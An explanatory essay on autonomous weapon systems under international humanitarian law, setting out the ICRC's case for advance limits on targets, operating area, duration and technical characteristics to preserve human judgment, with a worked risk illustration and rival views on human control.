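# Limits on the targets, environments and technical characteristics of autonomous weapons as a way to keep humans in charge of targeting

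## What an autonomous weapon leaves undecided when it is switched on

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once a person has activated it, selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention. Naval mines and ships' guns that shoot down incoming missiles by themselves are examples. Armed forces have had such weapons for decades. Newer ones can recognise more kinds of target and search for them further away, and governments have been arguing about them since 2013.

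The person who activates an autonomous weapon does not know exactly what it will hit, when or where. One proposed remedy is to set limits beforehand on what the weapon may attack, where and for how long it may operate, and what technical characteristics it may have. That person could then still judge the attacks that follow.

Much of the legal thinking behind this proposal comes from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a neutral and independent humanitarian organisation. The Geneva Conventions grew out of its work, and it promotes and helps to develop international humanitarian law (IHL), which governs conduct in armed conflict. The ICRC is therefore an authority on the law, but it has also campaigned since 2021 for a binding treaty on autonomous weapons, and some of its readings of the law are contested.

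The main forum for the dispute is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict particular weapons, such as incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so a few objectors can block a proposal that most support. This happened on 21 November 2026, when the United States, Russia and others blocked a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The parties instead told their Group of Governmental Experts, which has worked on the subject since 2017, to draft an instrument during 2027 and 2028, and postponed deciding whether it will be binding.

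### From the order to the impact

The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper of December 2025, describes how these weapons find targets. After activation, sensors measure heat, light, movement, shape, speed, weight, sound or electromagnetic signals in the surroundings. The weapon compares the readings with a target profile and strikes if they match. A target profile is a generalised description of a kind of target, such as the shape, infrared signature, speed and direction of a type of military vehicle.

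A target profile describes a class of things, such as tanks, not any individual one. It is only a stand-in for what the user may lawfully attack, and the ICRC lists several ways this can go wrong: the profile may cover things that are not military objectives, the sensor may misread what is in front of it, the software or fuse may trigger wrongly, and the strike may miss. Misses are an old problem in gunnery, but a badly drawn profile is a more unusual one because the weapon can destroy the wrong thing even when it works perfectly.

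An autonomous weapon does not need artificial intelligence. A mine's target profile may be just a certain weight on a pressure plate. *What are LAWS?*, a page by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), points out that a fixed sequence of actions with set parameters can make a weapon autonomous, and that AI merely extends what the weapon can do.

The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016) summarises an expert meeting at which a speaker described how the Counter-Rocket, Artillery and Mortar system (C-RAM) defends military bases. Before anyone gives an order, a command computer receives constant updates on the flight paths of civilian airliners and friendly aircraft, and uses them to work out the zones within which the system will attack once activated. The commander decides that the system is needed and orders its activation. After that, it needs no further human input to attack. When a mortar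 bomb comes towards the base, the sensors detect it, the computer tracks it and selects it as a target, and the gun opens fire. Rounds that miss destroy themselves, which lowers the risk to people underneath. The commander watches throughout and can shut the system down at any point.

Participants at that meeting asked whether events move too fast for a human to step in. The speaker replied that C-RAM runs only for limited periods. This is reassuring, but it does not show that anyone could stop a particular burst of fire. It suggests that the time limit provided at least some of the control that people usually credit to the human supervisor.

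A commander who switches on C-RAM leaves fairly little undecided, because the gun will shoot at objects flying toward a known base within a short period. A loitering munition leaves more undecided than a guided missile does when each is used to destroy an enemy radar. A crew that fires a guided missile at a radar somebody has found and identified knows which radar it is attacking, where it is, and roughly when the missile will arrive. A loitering munition is a drone with a built-in warhead that circles over an area until its sensors detect a radar emission of the right type, then dives on the source. Its crew knows the type of emission, the search area and how long the munition can stay in the air, but not which radar will trigger the strike, or whether any will. The crew also doesn't know exactly when or where the strike will happen, or who will be nearby.

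The guided missile could also miss, or a bus could drive into its path, but its crew had one particular object in mind and could judge whether attacking it at that time and place was lawful. The loitering munition's crew can make that judgment only about a whole range of possible strikes. The ICRC says that users "do not choose, and likely will not know" which person or object will trigger the weapon.

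In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac (2021) trace the user's ignorance to timing. Because the weapon's surroundings partly trigger the strike, a user can decide to use force further in advance than with a traditional weapon, based on assumptions about what conditions will be when the strike lands. Armed forces find this feature attractive because it lets the weapons keep working when an enemy jams communications and react faster than a person could. An army that wants those advantages has to accept some gap between activation and strike, so the practical argument is over how long that gap may be.

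### What counts and what does not

States have no common definition of an autonomous weapon. Liu (2025), in *International Regulation of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, still listed the definition among the main disagreements after the Geneva experts met in September 2025. The closest is the provisional definition in the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the working draft of the CCW's expert group on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS). This definition covers combinations of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator intervening in those tasks.

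The definition has three qualifications, of which the first matters most. A weapon can still count as autonomous when a human has set the parameters of the target. Otherwise, a government could argue that the technician who entered the profile had chosen the target, and hardly any weapon would count as autonomous. The second qualification includes weapons whose users intend only to damage objects or cause injury, despite the word "lethal". Boulanin and colleagues would drop the word, since lethality depends more on how people use a weapon than on its design. The third allows states to exclude certain types of system later, perhaps missile defences.

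Several familiar technologies fall outside the definition:

- **Drones with a pilot.** UNODA's *Armed uncrewed systems* describes aircraft that can strike far beyond the front line at little apparent risk to their operators. Distance does not make them autonomous. If a person watching a video feed picks the target and fires, the weapon is under direct control, however far away that person sits.
- **Weapons that lock on.** A missile may steer itself with great sophistication towards a target that a person has already chosen. The ICRC leaves such weapons out, along with those whose only autonomy lies in navigation.
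- **Software that recommends.** Decision support systems sift data and propose targets, and a person then decides whether to attack. These too are outside the definition, although much of the public alarm about military AI concerns them.

The last exclusion is the most concerning because the definition of an autonomous weapon depends on whether a person intervenes between activation and strike, regardless of how carefully that person checks each target. If an officer approves a long list of machine-suggested targets after a few seconds on each, the system does not count as an autonomous weapon, and limits on such weapons will not apply to it.

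Loitering munitions fall on both sides of the boundary, because an operator on the ground locates the target in some and onboard sensors do in others. An observer may be unable to tell which from the wreckage. This helps to explain why, as Swissinfo reported in September 2026, the UN and the ICRC could not confirm that autonomous weapons had ever been used. Swissinfo added that press accounts of AI-boosted Ukrainian drones, or of American use of AI to identify targets in the Middle East, did not rule out human control. Yet three months earlier the ICRC had declared autonomous weapons "already a reality" in *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026). The two statements probably concern different weapons. Mines and ship-defence guns are plainly in use, and the doubt seems to be about the newer sort of weapon that people fear will fail to tell a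 fighter from a wounded soldier.

Some experts would rather keep the older systems out of the discussion. The ICRC records that several participants at the 2016 meeting found its definition too broad for regulation because it includes weapons that states regard as lawful. Others wanted to distinguish "automated" from "autonomous" weapons, but the three speakers on the subject agreed that no clear line exists, because both kinds run without a human after activation. The broad definition is also useful because it includes weapons with a long record of use, so people can study which conditions made that use acceptable. Under this definition, calling a weapon autonomous does not condemn it, and the ICRC says it does not aim to ban all such weapons.

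### The weapons in service and how armed forces use them

Close-in weapon systems are fast-firing guns, mostly on ships, that detect and shoot at incoming missiles. Active protection systems do a similar job for armoured vehicles. In one called Trophy, radar detects an approaching rocket-propelled grenade, a computer works out whether it will hit, and if so the system fires a spray of small metal balls at it. Anti-radar loitering munitions circle until they detect a transmitting radar and then crash into it. Sensor-fused shells release charges that scan the ground as they fall and fire at a vehicle that matches the target profile. Mines explode in response to the presence, proximity or contact of a person or object, and the ICRC counts them as rudimentary autonomous weapons.

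The ICRC's account of how armed forces currently use autonomous weapons other than mines is fairly reassuring. They typically use these weapons only against missiles and other projectiles, military radars and warships, which are all military objectives by nature, meaning that their intrinsic character is military. Most of the weapons operate only where there are no civilians or civilian objects, or where barriers keep civilians out. Many stay fixed in one place. A human operator supervises almost all of them in real time and can intervene.

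This picture is only an outline, without counts of weapons or engagements, and the paper's own summary is more guarded, with supervision happening "often". Mines, which may well outnumber everything else on the list, do not fit the picture at all. Nobody supervises a mine in real time, and armies have laid mines with far less restraint, which led states to restrict them and then to ban anti-personnel mines.

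The supervised systems also make mistakes. A speaker at the 2016 meeting put the success rate of Iron Dome, an Israeli rocket defence, at almost 90%, but according to the ICRC's summary it had sometimes misidentified friendly aircraft as threats. Another speaker said there had been no reports of collateral damage from C-RAM in 11 years. Both systems are used against targets in the sky, where civilian traffic is sparse and flight plans are filed, so their record is little evidence of how a weapon that searches a road would perform.

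The ICRC points to changes in practice, including AI in targeting, swarms, and a widening range of targets and situations, including the use of offensive weapons such as loitering munitions. Autonomous weapons are also less reliable in war than in peacetime trials, because an enemy will try to hack them, feed their sensors false signals or disguise one thing as another.

### The rules that the user has to satisfy

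States agree that IHL applies to autonomous weapons but not on what it forbids. The *Scenario Compendium* (2026) from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, calls IHL the minimum legal threshold and finds no international agreement on prohibited uses or on shared measures to ensure compliance. In its draft, the GGE on LAWS expert group provisionally accepts that IHL places obligations on states, parties to conflicts and individuals, not on machines. So when a weapon strikes by itself, some person must still have met the following duties.

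*Distinction* means that attackers may direct force only at combatants and military objectives. Civilians are protected except while they take a direct part in the fighting. Soldiers who are *hors de combat* (out of the fight through surrender, wounds, sickness or capture) are also protected. An object is a military objective only if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it offers a definite advantage in the circumstances at the time. A tank normally meets this test, but a hotel that meets it while troops are staying there may no longer do so once they leave.

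*Proportionality* forbids an attack if the attacker expects it to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. The attacker makes this comparison beforehand, and both the harm and the advantage depend on where and when the attack takes place. For example, the same model of radar might stand on an empty ridge or on the roof of an apartment block.

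The rule on *precautions* requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and tactics that limit civilian harm, and call the attack off if it turns out to be unlawful. They must also give warning of attacks that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit it. "Feasible" means practically possible, given humanitarian and military considerations. The ICRC adds that choosing an autonomous weapon does not excuse skipping a precaution that another available weapon would have allowed, so a commander cannot justify failing to call off an attack merely by saying that the weapon acted too quickly to be stopped.

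The law also prohibits both *indiscriminate weapons* and *indiscriminate attacks*. A weapon is indiscriminate if, in its normal or expected use, users cannot direct it at a specific military objective or cannot limit its effects as the law requires. The ICRC thinks that systems that go on learning after activation would probably be indiscriminate by this test. An attack can be indiscriminate even if the weapon could be used lawfully elsewhere. Suppose that a weapon reliably recognises a type of troop carrier. A commander might use it lawfully in an empty desert, but activating it where civilian vehicles that could trigger it are likely to be present is an indiscriminate attack. On the ICRC's account, so is activating it without knowing what else in the area could set it off.

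States can identify an indiscriminate weapon before they use it. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions obliges its parties to carry out a *legal review* whenever they study, develop, acquire or adopt a new weapon, to determine whether the law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. A modification that changes how the weapon functions calls for a new review. But each state reviews its own weapons under its own interpretation of the law, and a reviewer working years before a war cannot know exactly where the weapon will be used.

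The user of an autonomous weapon bears the duties of distinction, proportionality and precautions. Lawyers disagree about whether those duties apply when a person activates the weapon or when something triggers it, because they disagree about which of these begins an attack. The ICRC argues for activation. It treats every selection and engagement of a target as a separate attack, which begins at the point after which the weapon needs no further human action. Because people must make the legal assessments and have no later opportunity to do so, the user has to be satisfied at activation that any strike the weapon might carry out will be lawful, across the whole area and for the whole time that it is active, allowing for reasonably foreseeable changes.

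The argument is persuasive if the law requires a person to make the assessment, but not everyone accepts that it does. Boulanin and colleagues describe two readings of IHL. Under the first, IHL regulates effects, and armed forces may use any mixture of people and machines as long as the results are lawful. Under the second, it also requires human evaluation and judgement. A government that takes the first view can delegate whatever the machine can do lawfully, but one that takes the second needs a user who, when activating the weapon, can form a judgement about strikes that do not yet have a target.

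## How limits set in advance keep the decision human

People can judge a future event if they know roughly what it will be like. A captain who switches on a ship's missile defences in the open ocean cannot say which missile the guns will shoot at, but can be fairly sure that they will shoot at missiles, close to the ship, with no civilians underneath. In its formal position on autonomous weapons, the ICRC (2021) traced their risks to "difficulties in anticipating and limiting their effects". Limits set in advance are meant to let more users predict a weapon's effects about as well as the captain can.

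The ICRC makes the legal argument most fully in its 2025 position paper. Put in order, it runs as follows:

1. IHL places its duties on people, so people have to make the legal judgements.
2. The user of an autonomous weapon must therefore judge every strike that the weapon might carry out.
3. After activation, the user can no longer judge the strikes one at a time.
4. The possible strikes must therefore be few enough, and alike enough, for the user to judge them beforehand.
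5. Only limits on targets, place, time and technical characteristics make them so.

A government that rejects any of these steps can resist the conclusion, and most of them are open to some dispute.

### Why a person has to do the judging

States and armed groups are abstractions, so they can apply the law only through human beings. Hardly anyone disputes this, and those who could do so have only one ground: some lawyers think that IHL regulates effects and does not also require human judgement.

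The ICRC concedes that machines can carry out technical tasks, but insists that people determine whether an attack is lawful and whether the machine's processes are good enough for it. A supporter of autonomous weapons could reply that a person could judge the machine good enough once, after trials, for thousands of later strikes, and that this would still be a human judgement.

*Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint report by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and the ICRC, gives three reasons why a single judgement of that kind would not be enough. First, an autonomous weapon relies on technical indicators, but the two sides of a proportionality judgement have no common unit. Second, the programmers make their choices before the attack, based on assumptions about its context that may no longer hold. Third, users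 must be able to foresee a weapon's effects to limit them, and even a weapon that follows fixed rules ("if x happens, do y") will have different effects in different surroundings.

Some experts at the 2019 workshop behind that report thought engineers might eventually overcome all three difficulties, while the others thought the law would still require human judgement. Both groups accepted that users today need some control over the weapon's settings, surroundings and operation, so a government can support limits now without deciding which group is right. It does have to decide before signing a treaty meant to last for decades, because if the first group is right, better machines could make the limits unnecessary.

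### What judging every possible strike involves

The duty to judge what the ICRC calls "any and all possible strikes" would require the crew of a loitering munition that hunts radars to consider where in the search area a radar might be, what is next to it, and who might be there at each hour of the flight. They would also need to know what else could trigger the sensor, how the sensor performs at night or in bad weather, and how it would react to an enemy's false signals.

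No one could meet this standard if it were taken literally. No gunner can guarantee that a shell will do only lawful damage, and the law judges attackers by what they could reasonably expect at the time. The ICRC softens the duty by confining it to reasonably foreseeable changes, and elsewhere in the same paper it asks for a "reasonable degree of certainty" about effects. The more workable reading is that the user needs good grounds to expect that every kind of strike that might realistically occur would be lawful. This is still demanding, because if each strike has to be lawful in its own right, as the ICRC believes, a foreseeable strike on a bus would be unlawful even if the weapon also made nine lawful strikes on tanks.

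Boulanin and colleagues offer a reason to place the duty at activation, and it does not assume that a person must make the assessment. They say that once the weapon is active, anything in its area that fits the target profile is in direct danger, even if the sensors have not yet detected it. They borrow the idea from a 1982 survey of military lawyers, who generally felt that an attack takes place whenever a laid mine directly endangers someone.

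The claim that users cannot judge strikes one at a time after activation is true almost by definition if nobody is watching the weapon. It is partly true of supervised weapons. A person with a veto could in principle consider each strike as it comes, but in practice supervisors often trust the machine too much or react too late, and jamming may cut them off altogether.

The ICRC says that technical features such as a sensor-based fuse do not in themselves fulfil the duty to take precautions. Such features, including a further check just before the weapon strikes, may well help, but the user still has to judge whether they are adequate for the particular attack.

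### Few strikes, or similar ones

The ICRC holds that a user can assess all the possible strikes only under strict constraints that reduce the number of possible outcomes. The similarity of the strikes matters more than their number, although every extra strike is another opportunity for error and for the surroundings to differ from what the user assumed. If a ship's guns may shoot down two hundred rockets over an empty sea, the captain can assess all those strikes with a single judgment. A weapon with three munitions might hit one vehicle on a bare ridge, another beside a hospital and a third on a road full of refugees. Its user would have to judge each strike separately, and would probably not know in advance that these situations would arise.

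The argument is weakest where its last step says "only". Better sensors could also make strikes more alike, because fewer of the wrong things would trigger the weapon. Continuous surveillance by aircraft or a good supervisor could also help, and the ICRC itself wants supervision wherever it is feasible. It is more defensible to say that these other measures will seldom be enough without the limits. Without a time limit, even excellent knowledge of an area goes out of date. If targets are not limited, the weapon may strike objects whose legal status depends on how somebody intends to use them, which no sensor can measure. And if the weapon keeps learning after activation, it may soon behave differently from the machine the user assessed.

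### Three kinds of control

Boulanin and colleagues sort the available measures into three kinds. They avoided tying the scheme to particular technologies so that it would also fit weapons not yet built.

Controls on the weapon's parameters of use restrict what the weapon itself can do. They cover the type of target, how narrowly the target profile describes it, the area and period of operation, and the kind and number of munitions. Users may also be able to program a list of places the weapon must not strike, such as schools and hospitals, or a fail-safe that deactivates the weapon if it malfunctions or leaves its area.

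Controls on the environment change what the weapon is likely to encounter. A commander can restrict its use to areas without civilians, or keep civilians out of the area where it operates. Keeping them out might mean declaring and enforcing an exclusion zone at sea or in the air, or using fences, warning signs or voice warnings on land.

Controls through human-machine interaction let a person supervise the weapon and intervene. They need a communication link, a trained operator, a display that shows the operator what is happening, and enough time to act. According to the report, a person who rubber-stamps the machine's choices may be operating an autonomous weapon "masquerading" as a remote-controlled one.

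Each kind of control has gaps that another may cover. A target profile cannot show that a bridge has lost its military importance. Fences and exclusion zones are hard to maintain in a city, and supervision fails when an enemy jams the communications link. The workshop participants tested combinations of controls in fictional scenarios on land, at sea and in the air, varying factors such as the target, the sensors and the likely presence of civilians. No combination suited every case. A weapon used against objects might do without live supervision in a few narrow circumstances, if the other controls gave enough certainty. A weapon used against people would probably need close human involvement in all circumstances.

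Supervision is the most vulnerable of the three to the enemy because it depends on a working link throughout the attack. A limit on area or duration built into the weapon can keep working after the link is lost, which is a good reason to set limits in advance even on a weapon that someone intends to supervise.

### An illustration with numbers

The ICRC says that changes in the weapon's surroundings become more likely and larger as the area grows, the operation lengthens and the situation moves faster. It gives no figures, so the following example uses invented ones to show how these effects combine.

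Suppose that a weapon searches for military vehicles in an area that also contains some civilian vehicles of similar appearance. Let *p* be the chance that it mistakes any one of these lookalikes for a target. Let *d* be the number of lookalikes per square kilometre at the start, and *r* the number that arrive per square kilometre per hour. The weapon covers *A* square kilometres for *T* hours. It will then meet *dA* lookalikes that were there from the beginning and *rAT* that arrive later, so

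expected wrongful strikes = *p*(*dA* + *rAT*).

In this example, the weapon misidentifies 2 lookalikes in 100 (*p* = 0.02), there is one lookalike for every five square kilometres (*d* = 0.2), and one more arrives per ten square kilometres every hour (*r* = 0.1).

| Area (square km) | Time active (hours) | Expected wrongful strikes | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.025 | about 2.5% |
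| 5 | 10 | 0.12 | about 11% |
| 50 | 0.5 | 0.25 | about 22% |
| 50 | 10 | 1.2 | about 70% |

The weapon is equally accurate in every row. A commander who activated it over five square kilometres for half an hour would probably harm no civilian vehicle, while one who left it running over fifty square kilometres for ten hours should expect to hit at least one.

Different limits act on different parts of the formula. A limit on area reduces *A*, which appears in both terms, so a tenth of the area gives a tenth of the expected errors. A time limit reduces only the second term, because it doesn't affect lookalikes already there. Keeping civilians out reduces *d* and *r*, and if both fall to zero the weapon cannot make this mistake. A limit on targets reduces *p* and usually *d* and *r* as well, since fewer civilian vehicles resemble a tank than resemble an army lorry. Ruling out machinery that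 changes its behaviour after testing helps keep *p* near the value the testers found. A supervisor who caught half the errors would halve the total.

In theory, better technology could make the large, long mission as safe as the small, short one by cutting *p* from 2% to about 0.04%. But *p* is estimated from trials, and an enemy can raise its actual value in combat by disguising vehicles or feeding the sensors false signals.

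Limits also make the user's guesses matter less. Suppose civilian traffic is twice as heavy as expected, so that *r* is 0.2. The expected number of errors rises by a fifth on the small mission, from 0.025 to 0.03, and by more than four-fifths on the large one, from 1.2 to 2.2. This difference matters more to the legal argument than the totals do, because the user has a duty to foresee the outcome, and the commander of the small mission can do so reasonably well even with a poor estimate of the traffic.

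The example assumes that the weapon observes the whole area, assesses each lookalike once, and has enough munitions to strike everything it selects, so a cap on strikes would change the result. The percentages also assume that errors are independent, which real errors may not be. If a flaw made the weapon misread every lookalike in 2% of missions, the expected number of wrongful strikes in the large mission would still be 1.2. But there would be about a 2% chance of around sixty wrongful strikes, and otherwise there would be none. The formula also leaves out harm to people near genuine targets. IHL does not set an acceptable percentage, so a person still has to judge what is acceptable.

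### The ethical argument from agency

The moral case for limits overlaps with the legal one but goes further. The ICRC's *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* (2018) draws on a meeting with independent experts in August 2017. Its central idea is human agency, meaning that a person's intention should connect directly with what the weapon eventually does. Some ethicists argue that a user who has chosen only a type of target, an area and a period has not intended any particular attack.

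Moral responsibility may weaken as a result. After a strike, investigators can explain that the target matched the profile, but perhaps nobody can give a reason for attacking that target in those circumstances. Boulanin and colleagues add that users who are distant from an attack in time, space and understanding may feel less responsible and blame the machine. Another objection is that how people come to be killed matters to their dignity, and that a machine acting on sensor data treats them as objects. This objection is strongest when the weapon's targets are people.

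Limits set in advance partly meet these concerns. They bring what happens closer to what the user intends, and the ICRC has called such constraints "critical from an ethical point of view". Yet the ethical argument requires more than the law does in several respects. A highly predictable weapon that attacked only lawful targets might largely meet the legal requirements, but still nobody would decide about each death. A soldier may also spare an enemy whom the law would allow them to kill. A weapon that recognised a white flag would not restore that freedom, because it would only be following another instruction.

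According to Boulanin and colleagues, the strict form of the ethical argument would require a person to reason about every use of force. That would rule out autonomous weapons almost entirely, except perhaps against unoccupied military objects such as missiles and drones. It would exclude their use even against a tank, which is a military objective by nature but has a crew. Someone who holds the strict view should therefore regard narrow limits as an improvement but not a solution.

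Not all moral philosophers accept even the milder version. Leveringhaus (2022), in *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?*, doubts that autonomous weapons leave a gap in responsibility, because the people who deploy one know that it may behave in ways they cannot foresee and they impose that risk on others. He gives some weight to the argument from agency, since human agency in war includes the ability to refuse an order, and an unsupervised weapon makes it impossible to revise a decision to kill. But he thinks that saving enough lives could outweigh this loss, and that defenders of autonomous weapons have to show that the savings are real.

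### Rival accounts of human control

The most direct challenge to the case for limits is that a commander who knowingly accepts wide parameters has still made a decision. Leveringhaus distinguishes the human programmer's large choice to attack a category of targets from the machine's small choice among the members of that category. He compares the small choice to the chance by which a mortar shell kills one soldier and misses another, which people do not normally regard as a special wrong. The ICRC itself says that a human always decides to launch the weapon and carry out the attack.

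This objection seems right about who decides, but it does not show that the decision is lawful. Someone who fires a rifle into a dark wood has decided to shoot, and may be fully to blame for what follows, but has not judged whether the target is lawful. The ICRC likewise compares using a weapon whose effects the user cannot understand or predict to "blind firing". Wide parameters take away the user's understanding of what the decision will bring about.

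The comparison with the mortar fits narrow limits better than wide ones. A mortar crew does not know which soldier will die, but it knows roughly where and when the shell will land and can find out who lives nearby. The user of an autonomous weapon is in much the same position when the weapon operates in a small area for a short time, but not when it operates over a large area for many hours. Leveringhaus reaches a similar practical conclusion for different reasons, since he considers it reckless to deploy unpredictable autonomous weapons in most settings, though perhaps not in extremely remote ones.

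Other writers think the debate focuses too much on the person who presses the button. Merel Ekelhof's ICRC blog post *Autonomous weapons* (2018) questions whether the operators of today's crewed weapons have the control that people assume. Her *Lifting the Fog of Targeting* (2018) argues for studying control across the whole military process of choosing and attacking targets. An essay from the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law similarly describes human control as the systems, processes and doctrines people use to manage war, not just what happens in single engagements. Roorda (2015), in *NATO's Targeting Process*, concludes that armed forces could lawfully use autonomous weapons in many situations if they followed steps like NATO's and people still decided when and how to use each weapon.

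These accounts describe modern warfare more accurately than the picture of a lone operator choosing a target. They also conflict with advance limits less than they seem to, because a commander who decides when and how to use a weapon in the conditions at the time is already deciding where it may search and for how long. The disagreement is over whether armed forces should set those limits themselves or a treaty should set some of them.

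Even so, Boulanin and colleagues insist that human involvement in design or planning is no substitute for control at the point of use. An engineer can choose a good profile for a type of radar but cannot know, years beforehand, whether one will be standing on the roof of an apartment block. Adding more people does not necessarily help either, since each may assume that somebody else has made the difficult judgement. Emily Defina, a legal adviser at the ICRC, takes the same view in Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control* and suggests that armed forces may need to run autonomous systems at human speed. Doing so would give up their speed advantage, which is one of the main reasons for having them.

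The military objection to demands for human control is strong when they require a person to approve every strike. The Modern War Institute's *What Is Meaningful Human Control, Anyway?*, published at the US Military Academy at West Point, accepts that such approval would count as meaningful control but points out that it would cancel the advantage of autonomy. Human thinking at the moment of a strike can be slow and prone to mistakes. Limits set in advance avoid this objection because the weapon can still react at full speed within them, without a communications link.

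A harder objection is that fixed limits could forbid uses that would spare civilians. The ICRC reports that the main ethical argument for autonomous weapons is that they might be more precise and reliable than weapons under direct human control. Suppose an army has to destroy a rocket launcher on the edge of a town, and can use either heavy artillery or an autonomous weapon that has a small warhead and recognises the launcher well. A rule against using autonomous weapons near civilians would leave only the artillery, which might kill more people.

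The ICRC answered in 2018 that claims of reduced risk to civilians were contentious and lacked evidence, and that any benefit would depend on how people used the weapon. Leveringhaus adds that armies that trust precise weapons may be tempted to use force in crowded places where they should hold back. Both points are reasons for caution, but neither rules out the case of the rocket launcher.

Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) propose "if-then" rules, which would be more flexible than a single fixed limit. The kind of human control the law requires would depend on the weapon's mission, where it is used and how it performs its tasks. Under these rules, a ship's defences might need only a supervisor with a veto, while a weapon targeting vehicles near a town might need a person to approve each strike. This approach fits the 2019 workshop's finding that no one combination of controls suits every situation.

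Flexible rules also have a drawback, because somebody has to decide which condition applies, often in a hurry and with an interest in the answer. The ICRC prefers specific prohibitions and restrictions partly because states already disagree about what the general law requires, and a shared rule would give them more clarity. A fixed limit will sometimes rule out the better option, as in the case of the launcher. If states reject fixed limits for that reason, they will rely on the commander who wants to use the weapon to judge how much control it needs.

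## Which objects may be attacked

The ICRC wants states to use autonomous weapons only against objects that are military objectives by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. In 2021, the ICRC mentioned this only as an example of how states might limit targets. In August 2026, after the rule had disappeared from the Geneva draft, the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposed restoring it: "That the use of LAWS is restricted to military objectives by nature." The rule uses a category from existing law, so its value depends on how stable and clear that category is.

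### The test for a military objective

Under Additional Protocol I, an object may be attacked only if it contributes effectively to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances ruling at the time. The Government of Canada's *Chapter 4*, the part of its armed forces handbook that covers objects, presents these conditions as two questions in a chart. An officer who answers no to either question must treat the object as civilian.

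According to *The Conduct of Hostilities and International Humanitarian Law* (2017), a report by an International Law Association study group of lawyers, the definition has become customary law, so it also binds states outside the Protocol. The contribution must be closely connected to the fighting, although a bridge or an electrical grid can qualify. Dinstein explains in *Legitimate Military Objectives Under The Current Jus in Bello* that the advantage must be concrete and perceptible rather than speculative.

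Most objects that meet the first condition also meet the second, and Dinstein doubts that any object meets only one of them in practice. The study group suggests one exception, an internet cable that carries military data. Destroying it might achieve nothing, because the network would instantly reroute the data.

An object can contribute to military action in four ways:

| Route | What makes the object a target | Example | What may change before the strike |
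|---|---|---|---|
| Nature | Its intrinsic character | A warship | Little, unless someone converts or wrecks it |
| Location | The ground it occupies | A hill overlooking a supply road | The fighting moves elsewhere |
| Purpose | What the enemy intends to do with it | A bridge that troops are about to cross | The enemy changes its plan |
| Use | What the enemy is doing with it now | A church steeple from which snipers are firing | The snipers leave |

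### Why nature changes least

The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that an army borrows to move its personnel. Suppose the army's enemy programs a loitering munition with the target profile of a bus. When the crew activates the weapon at noon, every bus on the road is carrying soldiers. By two o'clock, one of them has dropped off its soldiers and is taking villagers to market. It is a civilian object again, so attacking it would be unlawful. But its shape, engine heat and speed are the same as before, so the weapon would correctly recognise it as a bus and hit it.

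Targets by purpose add a further difficulty, because someone has to find out how the enemy intends to use an object. The ICRC argues that the clues to that intention are too varied and context-dependent to fit into a general target profile.

Additional Protocol I requires attackers to presume, in case of doubt, that an object normally dedicated to civilian purposes is civilian. The latest update to the US Department of Defense's *Law of War Manual* likewise describes a legal duty to presume that objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise. An engineer can program a weapon to hold its fire unless its confidence in a match reaches 95%, but that figure measures confidence that the object is a bus, not that soldiers are aboard.

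Objects that are military by nature are usually easier to recognise. The ICRC compares two weapons. One targets a type of enemy submarine by its sonar signature, shape and direction of travel, and a merchant ship is unlikely to trigger it. The other targets utility trucks that enemy soldiers have taken over, and may well strike similar trucks in which civilians are fleeing.

From such cases the ICRC concludes that attacking objects that are military by nature carries a "significantly lower risk" of hitting something civilian. It offers no figures, but the reasoning holds for any sensor that measures only physical features. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) identifies critics' core objection to autonomous weapons as their technical inability to reliably tell lawful targets from unlawful ones. Better sensors may reduce errors in recognising an object, but they cannot establish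 whether a bus is a lawful target if that depends on who is inside or where it is going next. The limit on objects addresses this problem of legal status and leaves recognition errors to other rules.

### Turning the category into a target profile

No sensor can detect "military objectives by nature", so somebody has to specify which sensor readings will represent that category in a target profile. In *Target profiles* (2020), Article 36, a British organisation that promotes public scrutiny of weapons, uses mines to show how far a profile can depart from what its designer intended.

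A typical anti-personnel mine explodes under anything heavier than about 10 kilograms, including a soldier, a child or a goat. An anti-vehicle mine may need more than 150 kilograms, so most people on foot would not set it off, but a farmer on a tractor would. By contrast, a target profile built from the acoustic signatures of individual enemy ships may match almost nothing else.

Under an objects-by-nature rule, commanders and lawyers would choose a class of object, such as a model of self-propelled gun. Engineers would then look for measurable features that civilian objects seldom share. Testers would present the weapon with lorries, buses and farm machinery as well as guns, and legal reviewers would examine the results. The commander would need to know in ordinary terms what sets the weapon off and whether any of those things are in the area, but would not need to know the sensor values.

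Article 36 illustrates the need for such tests with the example of a weapon that homes in on the heat of vehicle engines. If its makers tried it only on armoured vehicles, they might tell a commander that it attacks armoured vehicles, when it actually attacks anything with a warm engine. Suppose an area contains 5 tanks and 45 civilian cars, and the weapon strikes whichever engine it happens to find first. It then has a one in ten chance of hitting a tank, even if every part works perfectly.

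When a profile fits things outside the legal category, the designer can narrow the profile. The weapon will then miss more real targets, since a tank under netting may no longer match. Alternatively, the user can keep the broad profile and confine the weapon to a place without civilian vehicles. If neither is feasible, the user must leave the weapon off, because activating it would be an indiscriminate attack.

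A rule on objects therefore has to govern the weapon's target profile as well as the user's intention. Otherwise, an army could claim to comply by declaring that its engine-seeking weapon was only for tanks. The ICRC's 2025 recommendation is better worded than the sentence it proposed in 2026, because it covers both the design and the use of autonomous weapons, while the later sentence mentions only use.

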